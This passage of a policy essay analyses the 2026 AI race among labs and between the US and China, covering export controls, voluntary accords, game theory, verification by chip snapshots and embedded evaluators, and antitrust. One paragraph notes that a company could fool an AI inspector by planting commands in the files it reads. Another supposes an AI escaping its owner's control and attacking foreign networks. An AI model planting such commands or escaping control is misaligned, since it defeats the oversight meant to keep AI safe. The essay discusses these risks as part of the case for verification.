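The US government had already begun getting involved in the release of new models. In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system to give the government early access to them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called it an important step. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. In October, Lawfare described this as a licensing system in practice. A government can therefore hold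 back a single company quickly, but this gives the company's rivals a chance to catch up.

In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Making them binding would matter most in a social dilemma, where each company would gain by breaking a voluntary promise that the other five kept.

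The United States and China also agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for serious incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought these steps could stop problems from escalating. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel.

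Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to share good practice in testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side had committed to slowing down. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

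An incident channel helps with misunderstandings. If an American AI system escaped its owner's control and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning might persuade China that the United States hadn't intended the attack. But the channel wouldn't remove either country's reason to hurry. The promise about military decisions covers one dangerous use of AI and leaves both countries free to build more capable systems as fast as they like.

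### Dilemma or trust problem

The year's events don't settle which game the companies are playing. Alongside the July statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. That would be true in either game, since a careful lab gets nothing if its rival hurries. An observer could tell the games apart by seeing whether a lab still hurried when it was sure its rivals wouldn't, but no lab has been in that position so far.

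The answer affects what kind of agreement would work. If the companies only lack trust, an honest inspector may be enough, because each company will take care once it knows the others are doing so. In a social dilemma, a company gains by hurrying even when it knows its rivals are careful, so the agreement also needs penalties.

Some of the companies' behaviour doesn't fit the simplest dilemma. Anthropic admitted evaluators before any law required it, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November. But admitting evaluators may require little sacrifice and help a company win customers, so it is weak evidence that the company would give up a real lead. Amodei says Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That would be stronger evidence, but the claim comes from the company's own chief executive.

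The labs also release new models every few months, so the threat of retaliation can keep them careful even in a social dilemma. That threat has little effect on a lab that expects to win the race for good with its next model. The prospect of AI that improves itself could therefore undermine cooperation before such AI exists.

A single race can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that no leading company would ever let in outsiders before the law required it, but it can't show how often races end badly or what would have happened without the July statement. The participants may also have learned from books and papers about AI races, and some now describe their own situation in those terms, so their agreement with the theory is not independent evidence for it.

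### How inspectors could check

An agreement to slow down would need checks on whether anyone is secretly training a large model and on what companies do with the models they already have.

Training is easier to check because the largest models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. Inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the training the company had declared. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for secret training. If inspectors check 300 at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. This works only if the inspectors know where all the chips are and the company can't fake the snapshots.

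The proposed waiting period is harder to check. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to design its next model, so counting chips won't show whether it is waiting. Someone has to look inside the company, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

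Anthropic has given this access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Rivals that want reassurance would therefore have to trust both the evaluators' judgement and the company's reasons for any redactions.

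AI could help inspectors get through far more material. Suppose a company's AI agents take 10 million actions a day and ten of them break the agreement. An AI inspector that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent actions would catch nine of the ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Human inspectors would then have to review about a thousandth of the actions, but only about one in 1,100 of those flagged would be a real violation.

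Like an AI mediator, an AI inspector could keep secrets, reporting only whether a company had kept to the agreement. This might suit the United States and China, since neither is likely to let the other's experts work inside its best laboratories. But each would have to trust that the inspector contained no hidden instructions from the other side. The company under inspection might also learn to fool the inspector, for example by planting commands in the files it reads. If the inspector were a copy of the model it was checking, it might miss the same things the model did.

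Detecting cheating matters only if it leads to a penalty. At a 20% risk in the two-lab game, a lab gains 30 by hurrying when its rival takes care. If inspectors catch cheating half the time, a fine of just over 60 removes that gain. If they catch it a tenth of the time, the fine has to exceed 300, three times the value of the whole market. A court could perhaps impose such a fine on a company, but not on the United States or China.

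### Whether the race is exaggerated

The case for slowing down together depends on how much a lab gains by being first. If customers move easily between similar models, the first lab to release one may keep its advantage for only a few months. Suppose a lab that hurries alone in the two-lab game wins 60 instead of 100. At a 20% risk, its expected payoff is then 48, which is less than the 50 it would get if both labs took care, so the social dilemma disappears.

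Being careful can also help a company compete. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account. The approach is likely to work best for practices that job candidates can see, because a lab that quietly skips a month of testing may lose no recruits.

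People who describe the race may also have reason to exaggerate it. A company can use the threat of a foreign rival to argue against regulation, and a government can use it to justify spending. But exaggerated claims of a race can cause a real one. At a 60% risk, two labs that both prefer to be careful will hurry if each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will be careful. Berkowitz reports that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, and Chinese officials may plan accordingly, whether or not winning matters as much as he thinks.

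### Safety agreement or cartel

Competition law normally forbids the kind of agreement the leading AI companies would need to make to delay new models together. Such an agreement could let them spend less on chips while customers kept paying for older models. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Whether such a deal harms the public depends on how much danger it removes. Suppose a three-month delay deprives users of 10 units of benefit, including medical advances that arrive later, and a disaster would do society 5,000 units of harm. If the delay cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, society gains 50 units and loses 10. If it cuts the chance by a tenth of a point, society gains only 5, so the deal does more harm than good. The companies could profit either way, which is a reason to let someone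 else decide how long the delay should be.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can push companies to take more risks, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company that persuades everyone to slow down may keep its lead for longer.

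The charge of regulatory capture is strongest where rules cost every company the same amount. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 20%. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on smaller companies by applying the rules only to the most powerful models or by paying for the evaluators and audits with a tax on the largest companies. They could judge each rule by its effects on safety and competition, since a rule that helps Anthropic could also make a disaster less likely.

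### Rivals who don't slow down

Restraint by some labs can also let the least careful one win the race. If two of three labs wait and the third doesn't, the world may still face the risk that the two tried to avoid. Voluntary agreements tend to attract the companies that need them least, because a lab that thinks the danger is small has little reason to sign.

How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of their Chinese rivals and wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next. The lead is gone by the third model if the Chinese companies don't wait, but stays at eight months if they wait just as long. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the size of the lead limits how much care the leader can take.

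Amodei proposes seeking safety agreements with China while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. The controls could lengthen the American lead and give American companies more time for safety testing. They could also make China more afraid of what the United States might do with that lead. Patell and Guest focus mainly on the danger that such fear could lead to a preventive war, but they add that threatened governments might also develop AI more recklessly to keep up. In that case, export controls would give Chinese companies a stronger reason to skip safety tests.
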